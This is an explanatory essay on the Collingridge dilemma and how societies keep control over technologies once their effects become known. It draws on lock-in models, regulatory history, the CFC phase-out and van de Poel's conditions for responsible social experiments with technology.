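# Retaining control over technologies once their social effects become known

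## What is the dilemma of control?

The dilemma of control, also called the Collingridge dilemma, is the claim that people can change a technology easily only while they know little about its effects on society, and that once the effects are clear, change is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, who worked in the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in England, proposed it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Writers on nuclear power, nanomaterials, driverless cars and artificial intelligence have since used the idea.

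According to Collingridge, a technology's harm can be avoided only if somebody knows that the technology causes or will cause it, and somebody is able to change the technology. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. In the early years, the design is still open and few people depend on the technology, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify restricting it. Later, people know about the harms but can no longer easily change the technology. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes Collingridge's book on this point: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Collingridge called the early half of the dilemma the "prediction horn" and the late half the "control horn".

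Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but it could not have foreseen air pollution, lead in petrol, the drain on oil reserves or the changes in social life. People did complain about cars at the time, but a 1905 trade journal item, Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts*, gives the chief cause of ill feeling as the dust that cars raised in suburbs and villages. A government that acted on that complaint would have sealed the roads and done nothing about exhaust. The harms are now well known, but so much else depends on the car that changing it means changing many other things too, a condition Collingridge called entrenchment.

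Collingridge wrote that control is difficult and "not rarely impossible", which leaves room for success. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews several decades of regulation and finds the dilemma real but less disabling than its starkest form implies. New technologies often cause harm through mechanisms that are already understood. Chemists can work out where a pollutant will go even if the engine that emits it is unfamiliar, so regulators can understand the risk before the engine is widely used. Even so, regulators have often acted late, after millions of polluting cars were already on the road, and then caught up. The article counts this as success only where the environment can tolerate the delay. It finds the dilemma worst where the mechanism of harm is new, where the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or where the technology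 is a diffuse capability with no clear boundaries.

### Corrigible decisions

Collingridge gave up on predicting the social effects of technologies, but as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out, he did not conclude that control is hopeless. He worked instead on how to retain control once those effects become known.

Collingridge took his reason from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people can find errors in their beliefs but can never conclusively justify them. Collingridge applied this to decisions. In the standard theory of choice under risk, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products and picks the option with the highest total. Someone deciding about a young technology cannot rely on this total because they do not know all the possible outcomes, a condition Collingridge called ignorance.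 They can still choose options that would do little harm if the decision proved wrong.

In his sense, a decision is corrigible if people can discover its mistakes quickly and cheaply, and if the costs of those mistakes stay small and can be removed quickly and at little expense. One part of corrigibility is control cost, the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. A decision with a low control cost is still not corrigible if the mistake stays hidden for thirty years.

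Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, also draw attention to controllability, meaning how effectively, cheaply and promptly society can alter the direction of a technology. This differs from correcting errors. A country might routinely make carmakers replace faulty brakes and still be unable to turn from private cars to railways. Collingridge nonetheless treated three pieces of advice as equivalent: make decisions that are easy to correct, choose systems that are easy to control, and keep future options open.

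He turned the advice into features that a buyer can check before anyone knows what the harms will be. Where the cost of control was unknown, he favoured options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less money. He also favoured small units, short lead times and independence from specialised infrastructure. Finally, he favoured technologies that tolerate error, meaning that a wrong choice comes to light soon and makes little difference to the final pay-off.

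Suppose a utility wants 1,000 megawatts of new capacity. It can build one large station over ten years, or twenty 50-megawatt units at a rate of two a year. After three years, it learns that it needs no further capacity. If it chose the small units, it has 300 megawatts running and can stop building, whereas the large station would be three-tenths built and producing no power. If the forecast had been right, the large station might well have produced cheaper electricity, a saving the utility would give up by choosing the more flexible option.

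Collingridge applied this kind of analysis to high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes, the American space shuttle and, at greatest length, nuclear power. In 1983 he concluded that work on the breeder reactor should end because he judged it even less flexible than ordinary reactors. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts civilian nuclear power among the well-managed risks because of its safety record outside Chernobyl. That is a fair point about safety, but it doesn't address Collingridge's complaint that a country that had chosen the wrong reactor would find it expensive and slow to switch to another.

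None of this helps unless somebody keeps looking for mistakes. Collingridge called this monitoring, and Croy thinks it is perhaps the most important idea in the book. It goes beyond checking whether a system does what its makers intended, because the harm may be somewhere they never thought to look. Experts can hinder monitoring. Collingridge thought that those who work for large organisations tend to be optimistic about the technologies their employers favour. Genus and Stirling also recount what he called the Kehoe problem, after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, who so dominated the field that his findings fixed a mistaken threshold for safe exposure.

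### The hedging circle

A decision sometimes produces the evidence that seems to justify it. Collingridge called this pattern the hedging circle, and his example was energy planning.

Planners do not know how much electricity people will want in ten or fifteen years. They fear shortage more than surplus, so they make a high forecast. To meet it, they order more of the large central power stations they already have. Once the new stations open, supply is plentiful and consumers use more. Demand rises to the forecast level, which makes the forecast look sound, so the planners make another high one.

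Energy planners go wrong by treating failure to meet forecast demand as the error to avoid. Expanding the existing system then always looks safe, while energy efficiency or small local generation looks like a gamble. Consumers adjusted to the supply that was built, but they might also have adjusted to a smaller one. Monitoring is of little use because comparing the forecast with the outcome reveals no mistake.

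### What flexibility costs

Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive, and Croy uses this admission to argue against him. If nobody in 1908 could foresee what cars would do to the air, nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring the air or the cost of the error either. A developer cannot spend its whole budget on detecting and correcting mistakes, so it has to decide how much to spend on corrigibility at a time when, on Collingridge's own account, it cannot predict the technology's social effects. The mistakes may turn out to be trivial. And when a problem is urgent (Croy's examples include the search for a cure for AIDS), a less flexible route may be the reasonable one.

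Collingridge's partial reply was that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system alone, without knowing how it will interact with the world. This seems partly right. Lead times and unit sizes are visible at the start, so a planner can tell which of two designs would be easier to abandon. But the planner cannot tell whether the difference is worth paying ten per cent more or twice the price, and on that point Croy's objection stands. Croy's own proposal is more modest. He holds that ignorance is usually a matter of degree, and that a society should make sure at least some of the options under development are corrigible. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, worry more bluntly that people might stop developing new technologies at all if they took Collingridge's criteria seriously.

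### Anticipation and incrementalism

Most writers after Collingridge returned to the approach he had abandoned, trying to learn a technology's social effects early. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, divides the responses into anticipation, which tries to learn the effects sooner, and incrementalism, which introduces a technology gradually and learns from what happens. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) presents the same choice, between predicting possible futures early and keeping regulation flexible enough to follow the evidence.

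More has been written about anticipating a technology's effects than about retaining control over it. Technology assessment, the study of what a technology may do to society, began as work for experts. *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* (2009) describes how it widened into "constructive" and "real-time" versions, which involve more people during development, and then into public deliberation "upstream", before a technology's course is set. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) describes value sensitive design, in which designers identify the people a product will affect, find out what they value and translate those values into technical requirements. Responsible innovation asks researchers and funders to explore possible effects, listen to a wide range of people and change direction in response.

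All of these can catch a harm before it reaches anyone, but only if somebody has thought of it. Van de Poel adds that anticipation draws attention to thrilling but improbable scenarios, such as "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying robots consume all the matter on the planet. Eric Drexler, who came up with the idea, later conceded that it was unlikely and that other concerns about nanotechnology deserved more attention. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that effort spent on preventing foreseen risks often reduces the ability to cope with unforeseen ones.

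Collingridge belonged to the incrementalist tradition. Popper argued for "piecemeal social engineering", which means trying a reform in a limited part of society and learning from the errors. The political scientist Charles Lindblom held that people have too little information, and too little capacity to process it, to plan comprehensively. He thought they do better to "muddle through" in small steps, adjusting to one another as they go. Staged release applies the same idea to a product. The developer makes it available in steps of growing scale or access, and before each step uses what the previous one revealed to decide whether to widen access, hold it where it is or pull back.

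The incrementalist gives up speed and accepts that some people will suffer harm before anyone learns of it. Genus and Stirling see a tension between this approach and problems such as climate change, which seem to call for large and rapid transformation. Some harms also do not build up gradually. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) gives the example of large-scale quantum computers, whose core abilities could undermine current security protocols in a way that no later adjustment to the machines would fully repair. The same paper observes that in practice "flexibility" often shrinks to a periodic evaluation, which falls well short of the power to change something.

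### How later writers have read Collingridge

Genus and Stirling find that writers on responsible innovation cite Collingridge far more than they engage with his ideas. This is a judgement from reading the literature, not a measurement, but their examples support it. These writers quote the dilemma to show why early anticipation matters, though Collingridge recommended nearly the opposite. They leave out the hedging circle, his distrust of experts and his advice on scale.

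Genus and Stirling also criticize Collingridge. He wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, and in his later work he described trial and error as requiring groups that share power, each with a veto. But he does not explain how to decide in advance who counts as affected, how to bring those people into the decision, or how they would gain influence against better-placed interests. This gap matters for his central idea because a decision is corrigible only if someone with the power to correct it hears about the mistake. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) makes this a condition: an advisory panel may raise awareness, but it corrects nothing if its findings never reach the people who control contracts or deployment.

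The dilemma is also less precise about time than it looks. Liebert and Schmidt divide it into three assumptions, about time, knowledge and who has the power to act, and note that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. Croy runs into the same difficulty with the electric car of 1990, which was new in one sense but followed eighty years of experience with cars, so people could forecast its effects far better than they could have forecast the car's in 1908. Years since invention are therefore a poor guide to how much people know about a technology. They are also a poor guide to how hard it is to change, because that depends on how far other things have come to rely on it.

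## Why do technologies become hard to change, and when do they not?

People come to rely on a technology in several ways, and some last much longer than others. One is sunk capital, money already spent on equipment that the owner cannot get back. If an old plant costs 60 a year to run, and a better one would cost 70 (40 to run and 30 in loan repayments), the owner keeps the old plant. *Path Dependence*, Puffert's survey of how past choices constrain later ones, calls this the most trivial form of the problem because it ends when the old plant wears out.

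It lasts longer when other technologies depend on the first. Over half the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, which George Stephenson took from the coal tramways near Newcastle where he gained his early experience. None of the original track or rolling stock is still in use. But wheels have to fit track, and railways almost never replace both at once, so each worn-out part gives way to a new one of the old gauge. Neighbouring lines are a further tie, because a railway that changes alone can no longer run its trains through. Many engineers would choose a broader gauge today, but they do not think the gain would repay the cost of conversion. (A firm that builds its products on a downloaded AI model takes on a dependence of this kind.)

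Skills can tie people to a technology too. The economist Paul David argued that the QWERTY keyboard won because typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on it first. Offices then bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the keyboard that offices had. Researchers disagree about whether this left everyone with a bad keyboard. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis showed that David's evidence for the superiority of the rival Dvorak keyboard came from dubious experiments, and they cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at two to six per cent. The ergonomist Donald Norman puts it at about ten per cent. Puffert accepts Liebowitz and Margolis's claim that retraining typists would cost more than it saved. So a technology can be entrenched without anyone having much reason to change it.

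Interest groups form early around a technology because its benefits are usually immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread over everyone. Such groups can delay change, as they did with Britain's small coal wagons. According to research by the historian Scott, which Puffert summarises, modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent. But collieries and other firms owned many of the old wagons, and regulations required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay heavy compensation. The railways would also have saved little until they had replaced a large proportion of the wagons. After the Second World War the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries, which settled who owned the wagons and who would have to pay, and the old wagons were soon replaced.

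Competition between firms or states can narrow the choice further. According to Genus and Stirling's account of Collingridge, rivals who all believe one technology is the future compete to perfect it and stop exploring alternatives. The light-water reactor may be an example. Engineers adapted it from submarines, and Cold War governments hurried it into civilian use to show that nuclear technology had peaceful purposes. Experience with the design then made it the sensible choice for each new reactor, although other designs might have turned out better if they had been developed as much.

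Experts who are committed to a technology delay both the discovery of its harms and the response to them. Collingridge complained of optimism and the dominance of single authorities, and Genus and Stirling add unequal funding for experts on different sides and secrecy rules that protect key facts from criticism. This worsens the dilemma of control, because waiting may not reveal a harm if the people best placed to find it work for those who would lose by its discovery.

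### Arthur's model of lock-in

Lock-in is entrenchment that arises because each new adopter makes the same choice more attractive to the next. The economist Brian Arthur modelled it in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), a working paper that he developed into *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half (type R) prefer A, and half (type S) prefer B. Each buys once, cannot wait, and considers only how many people have already bought each technology.

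Suppose that an R buyer values A at 10 and B at 6, that an S buyer has the reverse values, and that each earlier adopter adds 1 to the value of the technology adopted. If *a* people have already bought A and *b* people have bought B, the next buyer sees these values:

| Next buyer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + *a* | 6 + *b* |
| Type S | 6 + *a* | 10 + *b* |

While the two technologies have similar numbers of adopters, all buyers follow their own taste. Suppose more R buyers than S buyers happen to arrive early, so that A has 12 adopters and B has 8. An S buyer would value both at 18, and we can assume they choose B in a tie. If another R buyer comes next, A has 13 adopters. An S buyer now values A at 19 and B at 18, and chooses A. With a lead of five, A wins every later buyer of either type, and its lead can only grow. B would have won in the same way if it had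 been the first to lead by five.

Since the next buyer is equally likely to be of either type, A's lead behaves like the number of heads minus the number of tails in a series of coin tosses. It rises and falls until either A or B is five ahead. Arthur shows that this is certain to happen eventually, and with these numbers it takes 25 purchases on average. A and B start with equal chances, but if the first two buyers are both of type R, A's chance of taking the market is already 70 per cent. Someone who knew everything about the buyers' tastes, but not the order in which they would arrive, could not have predicted which technology would win.

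In the model, the subsidy needed to correct the market also grows with A's lead. When A leads by five, an S buyer prefers it by only 1, so a subsidy on B of slightly more than 1 would change that buyer's mind. After another hundred sales, A leads by 105 and the subsidy would have to exceed 101. Arthur concludes that a government with a clear favourite should tilt the market towards it at the outset. Later, a small subsidy to the losing technology has no effect, while a large enough one makes buyers switch to it and drives out the winner. His advice is of limited use to a government facing the dilemma of control, because that government does not yet know which technology to favour.

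In this version of the model, neither technology is better overall. Arthur also described a case in which the market settles on the worse one. At the start, A is worth 10 to every buyer and B is worth 4, but A's value rises by 1 for every ten people who adopt it, while B's rises by 3. Everyone therefore buys A. After ninety adoptions A is worth 19, whereas B would have been worth 31 if those ninety people had chosen it.

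Liebowitz and Margolis objected that somebody stands to profit from avoiding this. An owner of B who could foresee its value could sell it below cost to the first buyers and recover the money later. Puffert replies that buyers and sellers of untested technologies often lack that foresight. This is a good reply, and it applies more strongly to social harms, because a seller has good reason to study its product's future profits but much less reason to study the damage it will do to other people.

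Not every technology locks in. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as builders use up the good dam sites, so later buyers choose alternatives and several technologies share the market. Two technologies can also coexist if the gains from extra adopters level off soon enough. Where lock-in is likely, firms may deliberately try to achieve it. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* quotes Eric Schmidt, formerly of Sun Microsystems, as saying that Sun launched the programming language Java on the basis of Arthur's ideas.

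### Where control has worked

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorted the cases he reviewed into groups. For each group, he looked at whether people understand the risk well enough to tell what would reduce it (the knowledge conditions) and whether somebody has the technical means, legal authority and political support to act (the control conditions). His groups rest on judgement, not on a count of cases, and he says they overlap.

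Regulators succeed with familiar harms, such as known pollutants from a new engine, because those harms are well understood, but control still takes a political fight. Advocates of control often lose the first attempt or two, because opponents can say that the source is too small to matter or that no practical remedy exists. Both arguments weaken as the industry grows and engineers demonstrate cleaner methods. In these cases, control became easier with time, the opposite of what one would expect from Collingridge's dilemma. American coal-fired power stations had been running for generations when tighter controls reduced the estimated number of deaths caused by their pollution from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010.

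Regulators have also done well where operators build precaution into their equipment and routines, as in nuclear power and civil aviation. The knowledge conditions are poor because serious accidents are rare and have complicated causes, but the control conditions make up for this. Engineers can install several layers of protection, competent organisations run a limited number of facilities or standardised machines, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety as such. Parson cites projections of no radiation deaths among the public from Three Mile Island in 1979 and practically none from Fukushima in 2011, although the Fukushima evacuation led to roughly fifty deaths among ill and elderly people. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident, and he cites a projection of about 4,000 later cancer deaths. He does not extend his favourable verdict to nuclear waste disposal or the diversion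 of material to weapons.

Parson's remaining successes concern dangers that arise in research itself. In the 1970s some biologists feared that recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, might create something catastrophic. Later fears concerned particle colliders that might set off a process that could destroy the Earth, and experiments to make dangerous flu viruses spread between mammals. Little was known about these risks, and experts disagreed about whether some of the disasters were even possible. But the research could still be controlled, because public bodies fund much of it and can halt it, and the scientists work in small, closely connected groups. The DNA and collider work went ahead after review, and no catastrophe followed. The flu experiments were still under an American funding moratorium when Parson wrote.

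Parson admits that some of this may be luck. The reviews may have given good grounds for going ahead, or they may have been a formality before a gamble. We can't tell which from the outcomes, because if the DNA and collider research had each carried a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, there would still have been an 81 per cent chance that both ended safely. The nuclear and aviation records are better evidence because operators have seen many smaller failures and learned from them. But Parson says that even these records, which cover a few decades, may be too short to judge the risk of very rare disasters.

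### Where control has gone badly

In each of Parson's successful groups, either knowledge or control was strong enough to make up for weakness in the other, while his difficult groups are weak in both.

He places artificial intelligence among the loosely defined technologies, along with synthetic biology, nanotechnology and cloning. Each name covers many activities whose risks have little in common, so people argue about "the technology" without knowing which risk they mean. Rules are also hard to write, because a rule aimed at the name may restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work. Researchers may also avoid it by changing their methods slightly, as they did with clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research. The classification fits AI as a whole better than it fits a single AI model, which has a name and a known developer but still has a very wide range of possible uses.

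Harms that depend on how people respond to a technology are hard to foresee because someone has to predict behaviour as well as physics or chemistry. Even a fuel-efficient car makes driving cheaper, so people drive more, and the extra driving can cancel up to a third of the fuel saved. Parson's larger examples include the effects of smartphones on road safety and on adolescents' social lives. Since the same phone can be useful or harmful, regulators have to focus on what people do with it, which requires watching millions of users, often in matters where people value their freedom. Parson cites the history of gun control as a warning.

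In nearly all of the most contentious environmental cases of the past half-century, people were already using a material on a large scale when scientists discovered that it caused harm in a previously unknown way. Smog from car exhaust, acid rain and the build-up of certain organic chemicals in animals all followed this pattern. Scientists honestly disagree about such a discovery at first, and firms with money at stake add to the dispute. Regulators may also lack the legal powers to deal with it. Parson therefore expects a newly discovered mechanism of harm to predict trouble better than a new technology does. Governments did eventually bring one of his examples, a group of chemicals, under control.

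### The phase-out of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are very stable compounds that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans, electronics and foam packaging. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms. Chlorine destroys ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. Because chlorine acts as a catalyst, one atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

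Aerosols were the easiest use of CFCs to give up, because other propellants could replace them. *A Walk Through History*, a timeline from the US Environmental Protection Agency, records that the manufacturer SC Johnson announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs as propellants. The United States then banned most aerosol products containing CFCs, with exceptions that included certain medical inhalers. The ban took full effect on 15 April 1979, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Refrigeration and the other major uses continued.

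In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe thinning of the ozone layer, now known as the ozone hole. On 16 September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which called for halving CFC production over the following decade. Du Pont, the world's largest producer, had promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if they proved a threat to health. But when three US senators asked it in February 1988 to stop, its chairman refused. *Du Pont*, a critical case study by Greenpeace, quotes his letter of 4 March: "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

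That same month, the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, announced ozone losses of 1.7 to 3 per cent over the Northern Hemisphere. Du Pont reversed its position three weeks after its refusal, according to the chronology in NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. The company now called for a complete phase-out and, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported, described the treaty's 50 per cent cuts as too weak. The United States ended production and import of CFCs in 1996, 22 years after Molina and Rowland's discovery. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), the Protocol has halted 99 per cent of the world's production of chemicals that deplete the ozone layer.

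Several things made this late correction possible. Scientists now had measured losses as well as a predicted mechanism. The harm depended mainly on chemistry and very little on how people behaved, so governments could regulate production instead of policing everyone who owned a refrigerator. And consumers could keep refrigeration because manufacturers could change the chemicals inside the machines.

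Suitable replacements did not yet exist for every use, though. In March 1988, company officials told the Los Angeles Times that alternatives for key uses were at least five years away (*Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*). Governments had agreed to the cuts before industry knew how to meet them all. The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* describes how the treaty and Du Pont's decision then set off a race for substitutes among large companies and start-ups. Du Pont was a leader in that race, so it could hope to sell the replacements for its own product. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026) also credits innovation, along with science and cooperation between government and business, and asks why the company had not used all three in the early 1970s. One reason may be that, before the treaty, an expensive substitute would have had to compete with cheap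 CFCs.

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many uses, do less damage to ozone but still some, so they have to be phased out too. Developing countries are not due to finish doing so until 2040.

Ending production did not remove the gases already in the air. The stability that made CFCs useful also keeps them in the atmosphere for decades. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked only around 2000, and the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* puts their decline since then at about a third, measured against the levels before the ozone hole. According to a 2022 scientific assessment cited in the same release, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

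The ozone layer's recovery will not be smooth. NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, reported that unusual weather had made that year's ozone hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. Without the fall in ozone-depleting chemicals since 2000, the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that space debris and emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals used as industrial raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

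## What does it mean to treat a new technology as a social experiment?

Decades of selling CFCs amounted to an unplanned test of what they would do to the ozone layer. Since the 1980s, some philosophers and sociologists have argued that many technologies reach the public in this way. They call the introduction of a new technology a social experiment, meaning a trial whose outcome is unknown and which people may need to change or stop. A company has to test a new medicine on volunteers, under ethical rules, before selling it, but it can usually sell a new phone without such tests, even if the phone will change how millions of people live. If selling the phone is also an experiment on those people, the company may owe them some of the protection that medical volunteers get.

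### How the idea developed

In the 1920s and 1930s the philosopher John Dewey described government policies as experiments. Sociologists in Chicago took a similar view of city life. One of them, Albion Small, remarked in 1921 that laboratory scientists arrange their own experiments, while social scientists mostly have theirs "arranged for" them. Between 1968 and 1982, American researchers studying guaranteed incomes did arrange their own trials, with comparison groups wherever they could.

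Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger brought the idea to technology in their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*. They argued that engineers experiment on the public because they cannot fully predict what their products will do, so the public should give informed consent, as patients in a medical trial do.

In *Society as a laboratory*, the sociologists Krohn and Weyer (1994) argue that society gives scientists unusual freedom to be wrong in the laboratory, and that knowledge has grown faster as a result. This freedom assumes that a failed experiment has practically no effect outside the laboratory, either because scientists can interrupt or reverse it or because its effects are tiny. A working nuclear reactor does not meet that assumption, because people living nearby suffer if the theory behind its safety is wrong. Its builders nonetheless present it as an application of proven knowledge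 rather than as an experiment, which leaves open who should answer for any errors.

Experts advising the European Commission made a similar complaint in a 2007 report, writing that citizens were routinely taking part in "experiments which are not called by name". Van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology who quotes the report, then tried to work out what would make such an experiment acceptable.

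### Effects that appear only in use

Testing before release cannot reveal everything. Safety analysts work from a list of things that might go wrong, and no calculation can show that the list is complete. Clifford Beck of the US Atomic Energy Commission acknowledged this in a 1965 internal memorandum. In 1975, somebody at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant started a serious fire while using a candle to look for leaks. A major reactor safety study published the year before had not considered that burning cable insulation could start a major accident. According to Krohn and Weyer, tests that took the new danger into account then found weaknesses in almost all American reactors.

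Other effects arise only when a product interacts with its surroundings. The insecticide DDT accumulates in body fat, and mothers pass it on to newborns. It also builds up in soil and groundwater, and insects become resistant to it. Researchers can study only part of this in a laboratory, because the effects depend on bodies, soils and insect populations over many years. They also may not know what to look for or for how long. The American Medical Association warned in 1948, when DDT had only recently come into use, that its chronic effects were "entirely unexplored".

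People are also part of a technology's surroundings. In July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The data tapes of Aegis, the ship's combat system, showed the aircraft climbing, but the ship's information centre reported that it was descending, and the captain took it for an attacking fighter. Investigators blamed human error. Krohn and Weyer reply that a badly designed link between crew and machine is also a human error, made by designers who had too little information about how the two would work together in combat.

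Van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have not operated it enough to judge its benefits and risks from experience. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in computer, was experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be experimental in only some respects. Operators have run nuclear power stations for more than fifty years, but they have learned little from this about how to store the waste safely for up to 10,000 years.

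### Unacknowledged and deliberate experiments

Dioxin is an extremely poisonous by-product of some herbicides and wood preservatives. In 1949, workers at Monsanto in West Virginia and at Boehringer in Hamburg developed a skin disease called chloracne. A Hamburg scientist identified dioxin as the cause, and Boehringer changed its process to produce much less of it. In 1957 the company wrote to all the other manufacturers of these herbicides about the danger and the remedy. Krohn and Weyer report that Dow, an American manufacturer, filed the letter and forgot it. Production by the old method increased. From 1961 to 1970 American forces used Agent Orange, a mixture containing one of these herbicides, in Vietnam, and data collected during the war showed that the herbicides caused birth defects.

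Ignorance was only part of the problem. One firm had found the mistake and a way to correct it, but nobody was responsible for making the rest of the industry listen. Van de Poel would call this a de facto experiment, because people were exposed to unknown effects whether or not anyone intended to learn from them. In a deliberate experiment, somebody would have collected health reports from every factory and had the power to halt production.

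Calling something an experiment does not make it a deliberate one in this sense. In 1993 Israel's transport ministry raised the speed limit between cities from 90 to 100 kilometres per hour, and two years later to 110. Hansson (2015) recounts in *Experiments* that the director of the road safety authority called the change an experiment. But it had no study design, no principles for evaluating the results and no death toll at which officials would end it early. Doctors asked for the kind of ethical review that medical experiments receive, but were ignored. Driving speeds and deaths both rose after the change.

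A social experiment can be scientifically well designed and still be unethical. Between 1963 and 1965, scientists funded by the Atomic Energy Commission studied how radioactive iodine travels through air, grass, cows and milk to people. At a site in Idaho, people breathed the air on a contaminated pasture or drank milk from cows that had grazed there. The scientists monitored the results carefully and changed the design from one test to the next. Krohn and Weyer discuss these tests as an example of real-life experiments that were "virtually criminal". Van de Poel accordingly requires both that people can learn from a social experiment and that it is ethically acceptable.

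### From medical codes to sixteen conditions

Van de Poel began with medicine because it already had rules for experiments on people. He used four principles that the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had set out for medical ethics: non-maleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good), respect for autonomy (protecting people's ability to choose for themselves) and justice (distributing benefits and burdens fairly, with fair procedures and protection for vulnerable people).

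He then read three codes for research on human beings: the Nuremberg Code, which followed the Nazi experiments; the 2013 version of the Helsinki Declaration; and the criteria for approving a study in the Common Rule, an American federal regulation. He marked each article with the principle or principles that would justify it. For example, he put the subject's right to leave an experiment under autonomy and the fair selection of subjects under justice. Everything fitted except some explanatory passages and two articles that gave duties to particular people, for which he added the heading "responsibility". This fit is weaker evidence for the four principles than it looks, because he sorted the articles himself and defined each principle so broadly that few moral rules could have fallen outside all of them.

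After grouping similar obligations, he asked whether each made sense for a technology. The duty to monitor carried over almost unchanged. Other rules relied on facts about hospitals. The medical codes require a study's benefits to outweigh its risks, but nobody can compare them while the effects are unknown, so he asked only for a reasonable expectation of social benefit. The codes also require qualified experimenters. Since a technology rarely has one identifiable experimenter, he asked instead for a clear division of responsibilities among the companies, engineers and governments involved.

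In shortened form, his sixteen conditions are:

1. No other reasonable means of learning about the risks and benefits remains.
2. Somebody monitors data and risks, with attention to privacy.
3. Those in charge are able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment.
4. They contain the risks as far as is reasonably possible.
5. They scale up consciously, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more.
6. The set-up is flexible and avoids lock-in.
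7. The experiment does not undermine resilience.
8. It is reasonable to expect social benefits.
9. Responsibilities are clear, from setting up the experiment to stopping it.
10. The subjects have information about the experiment.
11. Democratically legitimate bodies approve it.
12. The subjects can influence it at every stage.
13. The subjects can withdraw.
14. Vulnerable people stay out of it, receive extra protection or benefit particularly from it.
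15. The distribution of hazards and benefits is fair.
16. Harm is reversible or, failing that, those harmed receive compensation.

Conditions 1 to 7 come under non-maleficence, 8 and 9 under beneficence, 10 to 13 under autonomy and 14 to 16 under justice. Van de Poel took conscious scaling up, flexibility and resilience mainly from Popper, Collingridge and Wildavsky, rather than from medicine, as ways to avoid unforeseen harm.

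### The conditions that bear on control

Containment and conscious scaling up give a developer early control. Containment limits the harm any one trial can do, while scaling up determines how many people the technology reaches and when. A company testing driverless cars might contain the risk by keeping them slow and putting a safety driver in each. But if it then launched in five hundred cities on the same day, it would ignore the condition of conscious scaling up and lose the chance to use what it learned in the first city to improve the cars in the second.

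Later correction depends on monitoring, on the ability and willingness to stop, and on clear responsibilities. Any one of these can be missing even when the others are present. Boehringer monitored its workers and corrected its own process, but no one was responsible for the whole industry. When Du Pont first refused to stop making CFCs, it was able to stop but unwilling. Monitoring also has a drawback, because looking for harm often means watching people, which is why van de Poel links it to privacy.

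Van de Poel applies Collingridge's idea of flexibility to a technology's alternatives as well as to the technology itself. A product that its maker can easily modify may still be locked in if people have stopped considering other products or can no longer switch to them. Resilience is the ability to cope with unexpected harm. A hospital that installs a new computer system keeps some resilience if its staff can still work on paper when the system fails. Even a successful technology can weaken resilience, because staff get less practice working on paper when the system works well.

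Under the last control condition, harm should be reversible, but compensation is acceptable where reversal is impossible. Jan Bergen's work on nuclear waste sets a stricter standard, making reversibility a requirement for any responsible experiment. Compensation may be fair, but it is not a form of control, since a company can pay for the damage every year and keep causing it.

### Collective approval in place of consent

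Martin and Schinzinger knew that engineers could not ask every affected person for consent. They proposed spreading the relevant information widely and letting a group consent on behalf of people with similar interests and exposure to risk. Van de Poel asks whether every member of the group would have to agree. If so, one person could block a technology however large its benefits. If a majority is enough, the arrangement no longer looks like informed consent. For a new technology, the information that a rational person would want may also not exist yet.

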